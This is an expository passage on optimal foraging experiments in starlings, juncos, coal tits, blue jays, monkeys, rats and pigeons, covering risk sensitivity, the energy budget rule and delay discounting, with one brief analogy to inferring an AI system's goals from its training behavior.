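Rodrigo Vásquez and Kacelnik tried to separate these possibilities in 2000. They gave captive starlings two patches, each of which became depleted as a bird fed there and refilled when the bird visited the other. An aviary next to one patch was empty, held a group of starlings, or held zebra finches, which controlled for the effect of having any birds nearby. The birds in the aviary could not take any food from the patches, so the same policy maximized the forager's rate of gain in all three treatments.

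When the aviary was empty, the birds used both patches equally, and the theory of patch use predicted their behavior well. When it held starlings, the foraging birds fed more slowly in the patch beside it and faster in the other one. These changes in behavior alone lowered their overall rate of gain by about 24%, so they were no longer maximizing it.

Yet the same theory still predicted how the birds used each patch, once Vásquez and Kacelnik put in the birds' actual feeding rate instead of the rate the birds could have reached. An observer who took the slower feeding as a constraint would conclude that company had left the currency unchanged. That observer would be treating something the birds controlled as a fact about their environment, and so would count the effect of whatever made them feed slowly as a property of the patch.

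The 24% may not measure how much food the birds would give up for company. A starling that valued being near the others and one that merely found them distracting could both lose that much. Making the patch beside the aviary poorer could help distinguish the two, since a bird that values company should keep spending more time there than the food alone would justify.

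## Risk preferences that depend on energy reserves

Animals often prefer one of two feeders that give the same amount of food on average, such as one that always gives three seeds and one that gives none or six equally often. An animal that valued every joule equally would have no reason to prefer either, because its long-term rate of gain would be the same at both. Ecologists call an animal risk-averse if it prefers the steady feeder and risk-prone if it prefers the variable one. "Risk" here means variability in food, not danger from predators.

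A small bird in winter has reason to care how variable its food is. It can't feed at night, so by dusk it needs enough energy in reserve to last until morning. Suppose it has time for one more visit and needs four more seeds. It will die if it chooses the steady feeder, which gives three seeds, but has an even chance of surviving at the variable feeder, which gives six half the time and none otherwise. If it needs only two more seeds, the steady feeder is the better choice because the bird is certain to get enough. The bird's best choice therefore depends on its reserves, even though its goal stays the same.

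### The energy budget rule

David Stephens turned this argument into a general prediction in 1981. His model bird picks one way of feeding and keeps to it until dusk. Its reserves at dusk then follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and it survives the night if they exceed the amount it needs, *N*. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation in steps. The distance from the mean to the requirement, in standard deviations, is

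*z* = (*N* − *μ*) / *σ*

and the chance of survival is 1 − Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The bird therefore does best with the lowest *z* it can get. If two options have the same mean and differ only in *σ*, what matters is how *z* changes as *σ* grows:

∂*z*/∂*σ* = (*μ* − *N*) / *σ*²

This is negative when *μ* is below *N*, so more variability improves the bird's chances if it expects to fall short. It is positive when *μ* is above *N*, so more variability then makes them worse. With a requirement of 100, the chances of survival are:

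| Mean reserves at dusk | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

The energy budget rule predicts that an animal will prefer variable rewards when it expects to fall short of its energy requirement, and steady rewards otherwise.

An observer who tested only well-fed birds would find that they avoided the variable feeder, and might infer that birds always dislike variability. If birds really do switch to the variable feeder in cold weather, that inference would fail, but an observer who assumed the goal was survival would predict both preferences without refitting anything.

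### Three experiments on juncos

The rule could explain why earlier results conflicted. Psychologists usually worked with very hungry animals and found that they preferred variable rewards, while nectar-feeding insects that were offered plenty of nectar in the field preferred steady ones. Thomas Caraco and colleagues ran the first direct test in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The same birds preferred the steady reward when they could expect enough food for the day, and the variable one when they couldn't.

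In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) repeated the test on a related species under three energy budgets. A 19-gram junco kept at 10 °C with ten hours of light needed 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate 163 in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 to find. Caraco then removed the food for one, two or four hours before feeding the bird at a set rate. Each experiment began with 24 trials in which only one feeding station had food, so the bird could learn what each station gave. The bird chose between the stations in the next 25 trials, and Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

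Four juncos took part in 84 of these experiments, though not every bird experienced every budget:

| Budget | Seeds per hour | Seeds expected by dusk (602 needed) | Preferred steady | Preferred variable | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 120 | 900 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 90 | 585 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 60 | 270 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

It is hard to think of a fixed risk preference that would produce this table. But the treatments differed in the time between trials as well as in hunger. Caraco set the feeding rate by varying that time, so a junco earning an average of two seeds per trial had a trial every minute on the positive budget and every two minutes on the negative one. There is a serious possibility that the birds were responding to the longer wait, since the time between trials is known to affect the risk preferences of rhesus macaques.

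In 1990 Caraco and colleagues removed this problem by changing the air temperature instead. Cold raises a bird's energy needs without changing the feeding schedule. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson 2002) reports that yellow-eyed juncos chose between three seeds every time and an even chance of none or six. They were risk-averse at 19 °C, where three seeds per trial were enough to maintain their weight, and risk-prone at 1 °C, where three were too few. Cold may well affect a bird in other ways, but probably not in the same ways as a longer wait, so the agreement between the two methods made the rule considerably more believable.

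### The later record

Since then, tests have supported the rule much less often. Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) reviewed 35 experiments that manipulated animals' energy budgets while varying the amount of food. Only 10 found the predicted switch, according to *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023). Kacelnik and El Mouden also found that the proportion of failures had grown over time, even though a bias toward publishing positive results probably made the rule look more successful than it was.

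If reserves had no effect and each experiment had a 1 in 20 chance of showing the switch by accident, about two of the 35 would have shown it, but ten did. Selective publication could account for some of the excess, but the rule may also hold for some animals under some conditions. Lim and colleagues point out that the explanation Kacelnik and El Mouden prefer, which traces risk aversion to how animals remember amounts, does no better on the same studies. It predicts risk aversion whatever the energy budget, and only 8 of the 35 found that consistently.

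Starlings are among the species in which changing the energy budget did not have the predicted effect on risk preference. Abreu and Kacelnik (1999) tested this in *Energy budgets and risk-sensitive foraging in starlings* by offering the birds a choice between 5 units of food every time and a variable option that gave either 2 or 11 units, with the same average. An earlier study had found that starlings that were clumsier with the food hopper, and so got less from it, were more risk-prone. But clumsy birds may differ from skillful ones in other ways, and the relationship didn't hold up when experimenters controlled the food.

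One reply is that starlings are too big. They weigh around 80 grams and carry enough reserves to survive a bad afternoon, whereas a very small bird can starve within hours. Bautista, Martin and colleagues (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging in Coal Tits*, addressed this by testing four 9-gram coal tits, although they varied the delay to food and not its amount. One feeder delivered food after either 3 or 30 seconds. The other had a single delay, which the experimenters adjusted to find each bird's indifference point. For a bird that didn't care about variability, this should have been 16.5 seconds, the average of the two delays. A lower figure means the bird was risk-prone, because it would accept the steady feeder only if that feeder was faster on average.

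Each bird spent 15 days at 24 °C and 15 at 14 °C, with a cap on its food. In the cold the birds ate more but still lost about a tenth of their weight, so their energy budget was negative. Their average indifference point was then 8.5 seconds, and in the warm all four became less risk-prone. Both results fit the rule, but only one bird became risk-averse in the warm, with an indifference point of 29 seconds. The other three still preferred the variable feeder when they had no need to gamble. In most of the birds, reserves changed the strength of the preference but not its direction.

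### Why animals like variable delays

Animals prefer variable delays to food almost regardless of their state, although theory predicts that state should matter. Houston and Rosenström note that when a bird must reach a threshold by dusk, its best response to variable delays also depends on its reserves and the time left.

A likelier reason is that animals value food much more if it comes very soon. Under Mazur's formula for pigeons, with *K* equal to 1, food after 3 seconds is worth 0.25 of its immediate value and food after 30 seconds about 0.03. A variable feeder that uses the two delays equally often therefore averages 0.14, while one that always takes 16.5 seconds gives only 0.06. A steady feeder would have to deliver in 6.1 seconds to match the variable one. A rule that averages the rate of gain over separate items also predicts a preference for the variable feeder. Neither the formula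 nor the rule includes energy reserves, so neither can explain why the coal tits' preference changed with temperature.

Bateson and Kacelnik (1997), in *Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food*, separated a preference for variable delays from a preference for gambling. Each choice committed a starling to six food items. At the variable option, each delay was either 3 or 18 seconds. For six of the birds, the short and long delays alternated, so the total delay was always 63 seconds and choosing this option was no gamble. For the other six, the sequence was unpredictable. If the birds were gambling for survival, only the second group should have cared whether an option was variable.

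Both groups preferred the varying delay to the steady one. While the experimenters were first adjusting the steady delay, the indifference points averaged about 8.0 seconds with predictable delays and 5.5 seconds with unpredictable ones, both below the varying delays' arithmetic mean of 10.5 seconds. The birds given predictable delays pecked at the right times for each delay, so they had learned the alternation. Unpredictability seems to have strengthened the preference, but the birds preferred the varying delay even without it.

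The experimenters then doubled the size of each reward. This raised the starlings' intake during the sessions from about 1.0 gram an hour to 1.5, slightly above the roughly 1.4 they needed, but their preferences did not change significantly. This null result is weaker evidence because the birds got unlimited food after each session and may never have expected to go hungry.

Bateson and Kacelnik acknowledged that survival could still explain why the preference evolved. In the wild, variable food is nearly always unpredictable too, so natural selection could have favored a decision rule that responds to variability alone. Such a rule would help the bird survive in the wild but seem pointless in a cage where the delays alternate predictably. The goal of survival would then no longer predict what the bird does in the experiment.

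### What a seed is worth before dusk

Stephens's model unrealistically assumes that a bird can't change its choice during the day. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara modeled a bird that chooses repeatedly, based on its reserves and the time left. The bird should maximize its reproductive value. At dusk, this value is zero if reserves are below the requirement and a fixed amount if they are above it. Earlier in the day, the value rises gradually with reserves, because a bird that is short of food still has time to find some.

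The junco's two feeders show how. Let survival be worth 1, and suppose that the bird always makes the best choice between three seeds for certain and an even chance of none or six. Its reproductive value is then:

| Seeds still needed | One choice left | Two choices left | Three choices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7–9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10–12 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
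| 13–15 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 16–18 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

With three choices left, a bird that needs 13 seeds has a value of 0.25. Gaining three extra seeds would raise this by 0.375, while losing three would lower it by only 0.125, so variability benefits the bird. A bird that needs 7 seeds is already safe, so three extra would add nothing, while losing three would lower its value by 0.375. The bird's goal is the same in these rows. The value of a seed depends on how many the bird has and how late it is, so an observer can't use how much a bird values food at noon to predict its choices at dusk.

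Now suppose a bird needs 10 seeds and has three choices left. If it always chooses the steady feeder, it will get only 9 and die. If it gambles every time, it must win at least twice, so it has a 50% chance of surviving. It can do better by letting its later choices depend on the result of a first gamble. If it wins, it needs only 4 more seeds and should switch to the steady feeder, which is certain to provide them. If it loses, it must gamble twice more and win both times. This policy gives it a 62.5% chance of surviving.

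A bird following this policy may leave the variable feeder after a win, but never after a loss. It was gambling because it expected to fall short, and a loss leaves it further behind. Houston and Rosenström think researchers should test the rule by looking at choices after wins and losses, especially in animals close to the threshold. The evidence so far is discouraging for the rule. Rats that get the good outcome from a variable option are very likely to choose it again, and monkeys and people often stay after a win and leave after a loss. In the 1981 junco experiments, Caraco found that successive choices were statistically independent.

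However, an animal that is still learning has good reason to leave an option after a loss, because the loss suggests that the option is worse than it thought. A fair test would use animals that already know both options well and would examine each animal's choices in order. Most studies have averaged over those choices, which loses the information that could distinguish a bird tracking its reserves from one repeating whatever worked last time.

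### A second threshold

Other defenders of the survival argument think it leaves out reproduction. A bird with energy to spare might be able to breed, which gives it a second energy threshold to reach. Andrew Hurly developed this idea to explain why wild rufous hummingbirds preferred artificial flowers with slightly variable nectar volumes to those with steady or very variable volumes. The energy budget rule never predicts this preference, because under that rule either the least or the most variable option is always best.

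Houston and Rosenström give an example in which surviving is worth 5 and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. Suppose that a bird needs 100 units to survive and 130 to breed, and that its options all average 115. In colder weather, both thresholds rise by 10. The options are then worth:

| Option | Warm (100 and 130) | Cold (110 and 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 115 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 or 130 | 6 | 2.5 |
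| 85 or 145 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In warm conditions, a bird choosing among three options that differ in variability can take the moderately variable one for a chance to breed without risking its life. In the cold, that option could starve it, so the steady one is best. The bird therefore becomes more risk-averse as conditions worsen, which is the opposite of what the energy budget rule predicts for a bird pushed into deficit. Bateson found this pattern in starlings offered three such options. The colder the aviary, the more they favored the steady option over the moderately variable one.

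Hurly also derived two new predictions from the model and tested them. The hummingbirds should shift toward less variable flowers if the average amount of nectar fell, and toward more variable ones if it rose, and they did. These results are better evidence for the model than the original result, which it was built to explain.

But two thresholds can't account for everything the hummingbirds did. When they could choose only between steady and slightly variable flowers, they preferred the steady ones. In the model, each flower's value depends on its nectar and the bird's state, so adding a third kind of flower should not reverse that preference.

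The argument that equal danger cancels out also has an exception when there is a second threshold. Suppose a steady feeder is certain to bring a bird into breeding condition in three days, while a variable one has a 90% chance of doing so in one day and otherwise starves it. With no other danger, the steady feeder is better, since the bird is certain to reach breeding condition there. If the bird also has a 10% chance each day of being killed, whichever feeder it uses, its chance of living to breed is 73% at the steady feeder and 81% at the variable one. The daily danger is the same at both feeders, but a bird at the steady feeder must survive it for two more days before it can breed.

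Some field evidence suggests that breeding matters. In *Social class influences degree of variance sensitivity in wild Siberian jays* (2010), Ratikainen, Wright and Kazem trained groups of jays to use feeders with three color-coded options that differed only in variability. Breeding birds preferred high variability, while subordinates unrelated to them preferred low variability. A second threshold could explain the difference, but breeders and subordinates differ in many ways other than their prospects of breeding.

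The model is hard to refute because it allows risk-prone behavior on either a positive or a negative energy budget. A result that would refute the energy budget rule may therefore still fit the model. Houston and Rosenström suggest looking for the patterns that are hardest to explain any other way, such as a preference for intermediate variability or a bird that switches its risk preference twice as conditions improve.

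### Distance from the threshold

Lim and colleagues defend the original rule differently, arguing that it should hold only where breaking it would noticeably reduce the animal's chance of survival. Suppose the bird that needs 100 units can choose between a steady option and one with a standard deviation of 20. If both average 110, the variable option lowers its chance of survival by 31 percentage points. If both average 160, the difference is about a tenth of a point, and natural selection could hardly have shaped a preference between them. The same is true of a bird so far below its requirement that even an unusually good afternoon of foraging won't save it. Under this "gradual" version of the rule, many of the negative results come from animals that had little to gain by following it.

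The point is reasonable, but it creates a problem for the experiments that first supported the rule. Caraco's juncos on the negative budget could expect 270 seeds when they needed 602. The most variable feeder they were offered gave either no seeds or eight, with equal probability. Over the roughly 68 trials left in the day, the standard deviation of the total from that feeder is only about 33 seeds. The birds' expected total was ten standard deviations below what they needed, so choosing the variable feeder could not have saved them. On the positive budget, even the most variable feeder would have left them short only about once in 200,000 days.

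The balanced budget was the one where the choice of feeder should have mattered. The juncos could expect 585 seeds, just under the requirement. A feeder giving none or four seeds would have given them about a 31% chance of meeting it, while the steady feeder offered almost no chance. Yet this is where they most often had no preference. They may have been unable to tell whether they were above or below the requirement, and Caraco's estimate of it wasn't precise enough to determine this either. Still, the juncos had strong preferences far from the threshold and weak ones close to it, which is the reverse of what the gradual rule predicts.

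Kacelnik and El Mouden similarly concluded that the early experiments should not have been expected to support the rule, but their main reason was that the predictions assumed the birds knew all the probabilities. A defender of the rule could answer that wild juncos choose between patches, where one bad decision can ruin a whole afternoon's foraging, and that the birds in the aviary treated the two feeding stations as patches. That may be right, but the explanation then depends on what juncos evolved to expect, and the seed counts in the aviary no longer test it.

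The early experiments showed that these juncos' preferences depended on their energy budget. They were weaker evidence than they seemed that the birds were maximizing their chance of surviving the night, because a junco with a crude habit of taking risks when hungry or cold would have behaved in the same way. The experiments confirmed the predicted direction of the preference, but nobody had first checked whether the goal of surviving the night would justify a preference of that size.

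Caraco's paper also records a reviewer's doubt about how far the result would generalize. The juncos lived in good conditions that suddenly got worse. Where food is always scarce, a bird might do better to use less energy and keep avoiding risk, an option the experiment did not allow for. The starlings that had to walk or fly for their food did cut their energy use when the work got harder.

A stronger test of the survival goal would create the same small energy shortfall in several ways, such as cooling the aviary, cutting the ration or shortening the day. If overnight survival is what matters, a shortfall of 20 seeds should have the same effect on a bird's preference whatever its cause. The juncos' preferences shifted in the same direction in response to cold and to a lower feeding rate. In starlings, changing the food supply had no clear effect on risk preference, and cold was associated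 with a shift in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

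## Decision rules that match a goal in some environments only

A crude decision rule, such as gambling when cold or hungry, could explain the choices of Caraco's juncos just as well as the goal of surviving the night. Such a rule may lead to the same choices as the goal only in the conditions where the animals evolved or learned it. Experiments on delayed food have revealed several such rules, because laboratory schedules can separate time intervals that usually occur together in the wild.

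### Two ways of averaging a rate

A forager whose food items take different amounts of time to get can average its rate of gain in two ways. If the first item yields *G*₁ and takes *T*₁, and so on up to item *n*, then:

- long-term rate = (*G*₁ + … + *G*ₙ) / (*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ)
- average of the separate rates = (*G*₁/*T*₁ + … + *G*ₙ/*T*ₙ) / *n*

The long-term rate is the expected food divided by the expected time, and it determines how much the forager has eaten by the end of the day. The average of the rates for each item weights every item equally, however long it took, so a few very quick items can raise it a lot. The two are equal if every item takes the same time.

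Bateson and Kacelnik tested starlings to find out which average the birds use. Six birds chose between two colored keys that each gave five units of food. The variable key had a delay of either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. The fixed key had a single delay, which the experimenters adjusted to find the indifference point. After each pair of choices, they shortened the fixed delay by a second if the bird had picked the variable key both times, and lengthened it by a second if the bird had picked the fixed key both times. After each meal, 40 seconds passed before the next trial.

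Both keys gave the same amount of food, so a bird that maximizes its long-term rate should care only about the average delay, and 31.5 seconds at the fixed key should be just as good. A bird that averages the separate rates does a different sum. Counting only the delay, five units after 2.5 seconds is 2 units per second, and five units after 60.5 seconds is 0.08. The average is 1.04, which a fixed delay matches at 4.8 seconds. The prediction changes if the bird also counts the time it spends eating, or the whole trial:

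| Time the bird counts | Long-term rate | Average of the separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 31.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Delay and eating | 31.5 s | 8.5 s |
| Delay only | 31.5 s | 4.8 s |

The starlings settled at 5.61 seconds, which did not differ significantly from the predicted 4.8 seconds but did differ from every other prediction in the table. They behaved as if they averaged the separate rates and ignored the time they took to peck, the time they spent eating and the 40 seconds between trials.

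This way of choosing can reduce a bird's long-term food intake. In an earlier experiment, starlings strongly preferred the same variable option to a fixed 20-second delay. With the intervals used here, that preference would reduce intake by about 15%.

The adjusting procedure seems sound, because when both keys had a single delay and one was set at 20 seconds, the other settled at an average of 21.8 seconds. But when Bateson and Kacelnik adjusted the amount of food instead of the delay, four of the six birds kept choosing the variable key no matter how much food the other key gave. If the birds were averaging the separate rates, they should have been indifferent at about 21 units, which may be more than a starling can eat at once.

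A third experiment therefore used smaller quantities. The variable key gave two units after 5 or 20 seconds, and the fixed key gave an adjustable amount after 20 seconds. Long-term rate predicted indifference at 2.3 units if the birds counted the whole trial and 3.2 if they counted only the delay. The average of the separate rates predicted 5.0 units for the delay alone and 4.6 for delay and eating. The birds settled at 4.25, significantly above both long-term predictions. This result was compatible with both predictions from the average of the separate rates, so it doesn't show whether the birds ignored the time spent eating.

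### Formulas that transferred and one that did not

The two starling experiments can also test whether a discount rate fitted to one predicts choices in the other. Suppose that food loses a constant share of its value for each second of delay, as it should if something might interrupt the meal at any moment. The loss would have to be about 20% per second to produce the indifference point of 5.61 seconds in the first titration. At that rate, the birds in the third experiment would be indifferent at about 29 units of food, nearly seven times the actual figure.

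Mazur's formula does far better. With *K* set to 1, roughly the value he found in pigeons, it predicts 5.62 seconds and 4.5 units. The first prediction is nearly perfect partly by luck, because individual birds varied, but a value fitted to one species still predicted the choices of another. With this *K*, the formula averages the separate rates after adding one second to every delay, so these experiments can hardly distinguish it from the simpler average.

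A loss of 20% per second is also implausible as an estimate of real danger. It would mean that something interrupts a starling's meal every four or five seconds, whereas these birds had completed thousands of trials without losing a reward. *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis* (Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea on blue jays by varying how often interruptions came and how long they lasted, and the jays' choices did not support it. The energy budget rule could explain why hungry birds prefer variable delays, but it does not predict a value at which they should become indifferent.

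### Why the wrong average might survive

Bateson and Kacelnik found no convincing reason why the average of the separate rates should serve a starling better than the long-term rate. The starlings pecked fastest when food was due, which shows that they remembered the delays. This contradicts one proposed explanation for using the average, that an animal stores each meal only as food divided by time and keeps no record of the times themselves.

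Another possibility was that the birds remembered only their last experience of each key. This would work well where quick finds come in runs, since a bird could return to an option while it was still yielding food quickly. In this experiment, however, a bird with a one-item memory would have raised the adjustable delay to around 60 seconds.

The remaining suggestion is that the choice of average rarely matters in the wild. If a food source takes 8 seconds half the time and 12 seconds the other half, it is equivalent to a steady 10 seconds when judged by long-term rate, and to a steady 9.6 when judged by the average of the separate rates. A bird using the wrong average would make a mistake only when the alternative took between 9.6 and 10 seconds, and it would lose very little. With delays of 2.5 and 60.5 seconds, it would make a mistake whenever the alternative took between 4.8 and 31.5.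 If wild starlings seldom find food almost instantly, natural selection could easily have failed to remove the rule. Researchers can check this by timing how long wild birds take between finds.

It is less obvious why the birds ignored the 40 seconds between trials, when starlings do take account of travel time between patches. Bateson and Kacelnik pointed out that travel comes between the decision to leave and the next food, while the interval in their experiment came after the bird had eaten. A wild bird may never have to wait after a meal before it can make its next choice.

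### A short-sighted rule that works in patches

In 2001 Stephens and Anderson based an experiment on this difference. *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) describes their experiment, which gave blue jays the same economic problem in two forms. In the two-option task, a jay waited through an interval and then chose between two food pellets after a short delay and four after a longer one. In the patch task, it waited through the same interval, hopped to a perch and received two pellets after the short delay. It could then stay for two more or leave, which started the next interval. Leaving matched the smaller reward in food and time, and staying matched the larger one.

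Stephens and Anderson proposed that jays use one rule in both tasks, dividing the amount of food they would get next by the time from the decision until it arrives. With a short delay of 5 seconds and a long one of 60, both among the values they used, a jay following the rule in the two-option task would compare two pellets in 5 seconds with four in 60, and pick the smaller reward every time. In the patch task, the jay has already eaten the first two pellets when it decides. If the interval is 60 seconds, staying brings two more pellets in 55 seconds and leaving brings two in 65, so a jay following the rule would stay.

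| Interval | Pellets per minute, always smaller or leave | Pellets per minute, always larger or stay | Rule's choice with two options | Rule's choice in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 3.4 | 2.7 | Smaller | Leave |
| 60 s | 1.8 | 2.0 | Smaller | Stay |
| 90 s | 1.3 | 1.6 | Smaller | Stay |

The rule makes the best choice in the patch task at all three intervals, but in the two-option task only at the shortest. This is no accident of the numbers. Let *τ* be the interval, *t*₁ and *t*₂ the waits for the first and second deliveries, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ their sizes. Staying gives the higher long-term rate when

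(*B*₁ + *B*₂) / (*τ* + *t*₁ + *t*₂) > *B*₁ / (*τ* + *t*₁)

Multiplying out and canceling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

*B*₂ / *t*₂ > *B*₁ / (*τ* + *t*₁)

which is exactly the comparison the short-sighted rule makes. In the two-option task the rule compares rewards without *τ*, because the interval comes after the food.

The jays' behavior fitted this account fairly well. Across 12 matched pairs of conditions, their choices in the patch task tracked the long-term rate, and they strongly preferred the better option when the difference was large. In the two-option task, they responded only weakly to long-term rate and often took the smaller reward when doing so got them less food in the long run.

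Stevens and Stephens add that short-sightedness may have an advantage. Animals time long intervals less accurately than short ones, so 3 seconds is easier to tell from 5 than 11 is from 13. A bird that ignores an 8-second interval common to both options may therefore make fewer mistakes than one that includes it.

*Choice and context* (Stephens and McLinn, 2003) reports two follow-up experiments on blue jays, the first of which did not support a single simple rule for both tasks. That experiment included a reversed patch task, where the jay received four pellets first and could then stay for two more or leave for the next four. The jay was then choosing between two pellets after a short delay and four after 60 seconds, as in the two-option task. The short-sighted rule predicts the same choices in these two tasks, but the jays chose the larger reward much more often in the reversed patch task.

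The second experiment did support part of the account. Stephens and McLinn varied the travel time and the first wait in the patch while keeping their sum constant. The split between them made no difference, so the jays may have treated the two as one delay before food.

### A misjudged wait after food

An animal might also choose the smaller reward because it has misunderstood the task. If it doesn't realize how long it must wait after eating, it will overestimate the rate it gets from quick rewards. It could still be trying to maximize its long-term rate (its currency, in ecologists' terms) while misjudging the wait (a constraint).

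The possible explanations for impatience predict different behavior when the conditions change:

| Explanation | Experimenter signals the wait after food | Animal moves to a patch task |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted rule | No change | Chooses well in jays' two-delivery patches |
| Steep discounting of delayed food | No change | Stays too long |
| Misjudged wait after food | Becomes more patient | Chooses well if it learns the travel time |

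In a 2013 task that Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden gave monkeys, a wait after each reward brought every trial to six seconds, so choosing the larger reward always gave the higher long-term rate. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, they assumed that the monkeys maximized long-term rate and estimated how long the monkeys must have thought the wait was. The estimates were shorter than the real wait, both in this task and when the same fixed wait of up to ten seconds followed either choice.

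Undercounting the wait after a drink could change which drink a monkey chooses. Suppose it can have 75 microliters (µl) of juice after 1 second, followed by a 6-second wait, or 135 µl after 4 seconds, followed by a 3-second wait. Each choice takes 7 seconds, so the larger drink brings more juice per second. If the monkey counts only a quarter of the wait afterward, the smaller drink seems to bring 30 µl per second and the larger one 28. If it counts half, the larger drink seems to bring more, at 25 µl per second compared with 19.

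But the estimated wait isn't independent evidence of a misunderstanding. As with the honeybees' load cost, the researchers assumed a currency and adjusted a constraint until the model fitted the data. A monkey that fully understood the wait but preferred quick rewards could have produced similar estimates.

Signaling the wait is a better test. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that animals became more patient when experimenters displayed the length of the wait or marked its end with a small extra reward. This suggests that their impatience came at least partly from misunderstanding the wait, and not only from a fixed short-sighted rule or a fixed discount rate.

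*Rationalizing Decision-Making* argues that this is probably not the whole explanation, because monkeys and other animals usually judge intervals of seconds to minutes much more accurately than these estimates imply. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests that an animal attends less to time when nothing it does can affect the outcome. This could answer the objection, because the monkey might be able to time the wait accurately but not attend to it closely enough to do so.

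Kane and colleagues found that underestimating the wait after each reward did not explain why their rats stayed too long in a patch. The rats could press a lever for sugar water, getting less with each press, or leave for a fresh patch, which became available after a delay. They consistently overstayed, by about three presses on average in one experiment. In another, Kane and colleagues lengthened the wait after each reward from 3 seconds to 12, which should make leaving more attractive, and the rats left about 1.4 presses earlier. If the rats had underestimated the wait, they should have overstayed by more when it was longer, but they overstayed by the same amount.

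### Carrying a discount rate into a patch

*Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015) tested whether a discount rate transfers between tasks. Four rhesus monkeys did a two-option task and a patch task in the same sessions. Their choices in the two-option task fitted Mazur's formula with *K* between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, so a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved the value of a reward.

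In the patch task, a monkey that stayed got a drink after 0.6 seconds. The first drink was 333 µl, and each later one was about 22 µl smaller than the one before. A monkey that left got no drink and had to wait 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, but the next drink was full size again. A monkey with such steep discounting should stay far too long, because leaving delays the next drink.

All four monkeys left much earlier than their discount rates predicted. After Blanchard and Hayden excluded extreme cases, most of them probably accidental departures, three monkeys stayed slightly longer than the best policy required and one did not differ from it significantly. For every monkey, long-term rate predicted leaving times better than the discount rate did, with no parameters fitted to the monkeys' choices.

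The task also counts against the short-sighted rule. If decision time is excluded, a monkey facing the 4.8-second delay does best by taking 8 drinks and moving on. A monkey following the short-sighted rule would compare the next drink, 0.6 seconds away, with only the first drink in the new patch, 6.4 seconds away, and leave out the good drinks that follow it. It would stay for 14 drinks, which lowers its intake by about 14%. The rule worked for the jays because a bird that always leaves a two-delivery patch gets only the first delivery each time.

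Blanchard and Hayden also found that a monkey's discount rate on a given day did not predict how long it overstayed in patches that day. This is weaker evidence against a stable time preference, since the monkeys were well trained and much of the day-to-day variation may have been noise.

Kane and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their experiments with rats. They argued that earlier attempts to apply discount rates from one task to another had failed because the usual models of two-option choices consider only the current reward, and because researchers had tried only one-parameter discounting formulas. Blanchard and Hayden included later rewards when they predicted patch leaving, but they had estimated the discount parameter *K* from single choices.

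The model that best fitted the rats in both tasks has one component that falls quickly with delay and another that falls slowly, and it includes future rewards. Its flexibility gives it an advantage in comparisons of fit, but Kane and colleagues also tested whether it transferred between tasks. For some rats, the model fitted only to their patch behavior matched their two-option choices as well as a model fitted directly to those choices. Some of the rats' mistakes also looked like discounting. The rats were more sensitive to a delay before the reward than to one after it, and they stayed for more presses when the experimenters doubled every reward and every delay, which leaves the long-term rates in the same proportion.

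A discount rate transferred between tasks in some rats but not in monkeys. The difference may lie in the species, the tasks or the formulas, and fitting the rats' model to the monkeys' choices would help determine which. If Kane and colleagues are right, a rat's discounting function should also predict when it will leave a new kind of patch. If the monkeys simply misunderstood the two-option task, their discount rates would predict little about their choices in tasks that aren't confusing in the same way.

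### Pigeons that would not leave

In *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) gave six pigeons the jays' two-option task and both versions of the patch task. The smaller reward was two deliveries of wheat after 5, 30 or 55 seconds, and the larger was four deliveries after 60 seconds. The interval between trials was 40 seconds, and in the reversed patch task it counted toward the 60-second delay.

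The tasks were not as equivalent as they look. A pigeon that stays in the reversed patch gets all six deliveries, while one that leaves gets four and starts again sooner. Leaving out the time spent eating, the two policies bring in the following number of deliveries per minute:

| Delay to smaller reward | Ordinary patch: leave | Ordinary patch: stay | Reversed patch: leave | Reversed patch: stay |
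|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 30 s | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 55 s | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The pigeons nearly always preferred to stay in the ordinary patch. They also preferred to stay in the reversed patch, even when they got less food by doing so. An observer who saw only the 30- and 55-second conditions would conclude that the birds were patient and maximized their long-term rate, because patience and a tendency to stay put lead to the same choices in the ordinary patch. Training may likewise fail to distinguish between two goals that both fit an AI system's learned behavior.

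The clearest case came when Gomes-Ng and colleagues set both delays in the reversed patch to 60 seconds. The pigeons still preferred to stay for two deliveries when they could leave and get four just as soon. No discount rate, however steep, can explain that, and neither can the short-sighted rule. They stayed even when this meant switching to a different key, so they weren't just pecking in the same place.

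Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that pigeons follow a rule of staying where they have just found food. This rule would suit a seed-eating bird, because one grain of wheat usually means more are nearby. Blue jays hide their food in many scattered places, which may be why Stephens and McLinn's jays left the reversed patch more readily.

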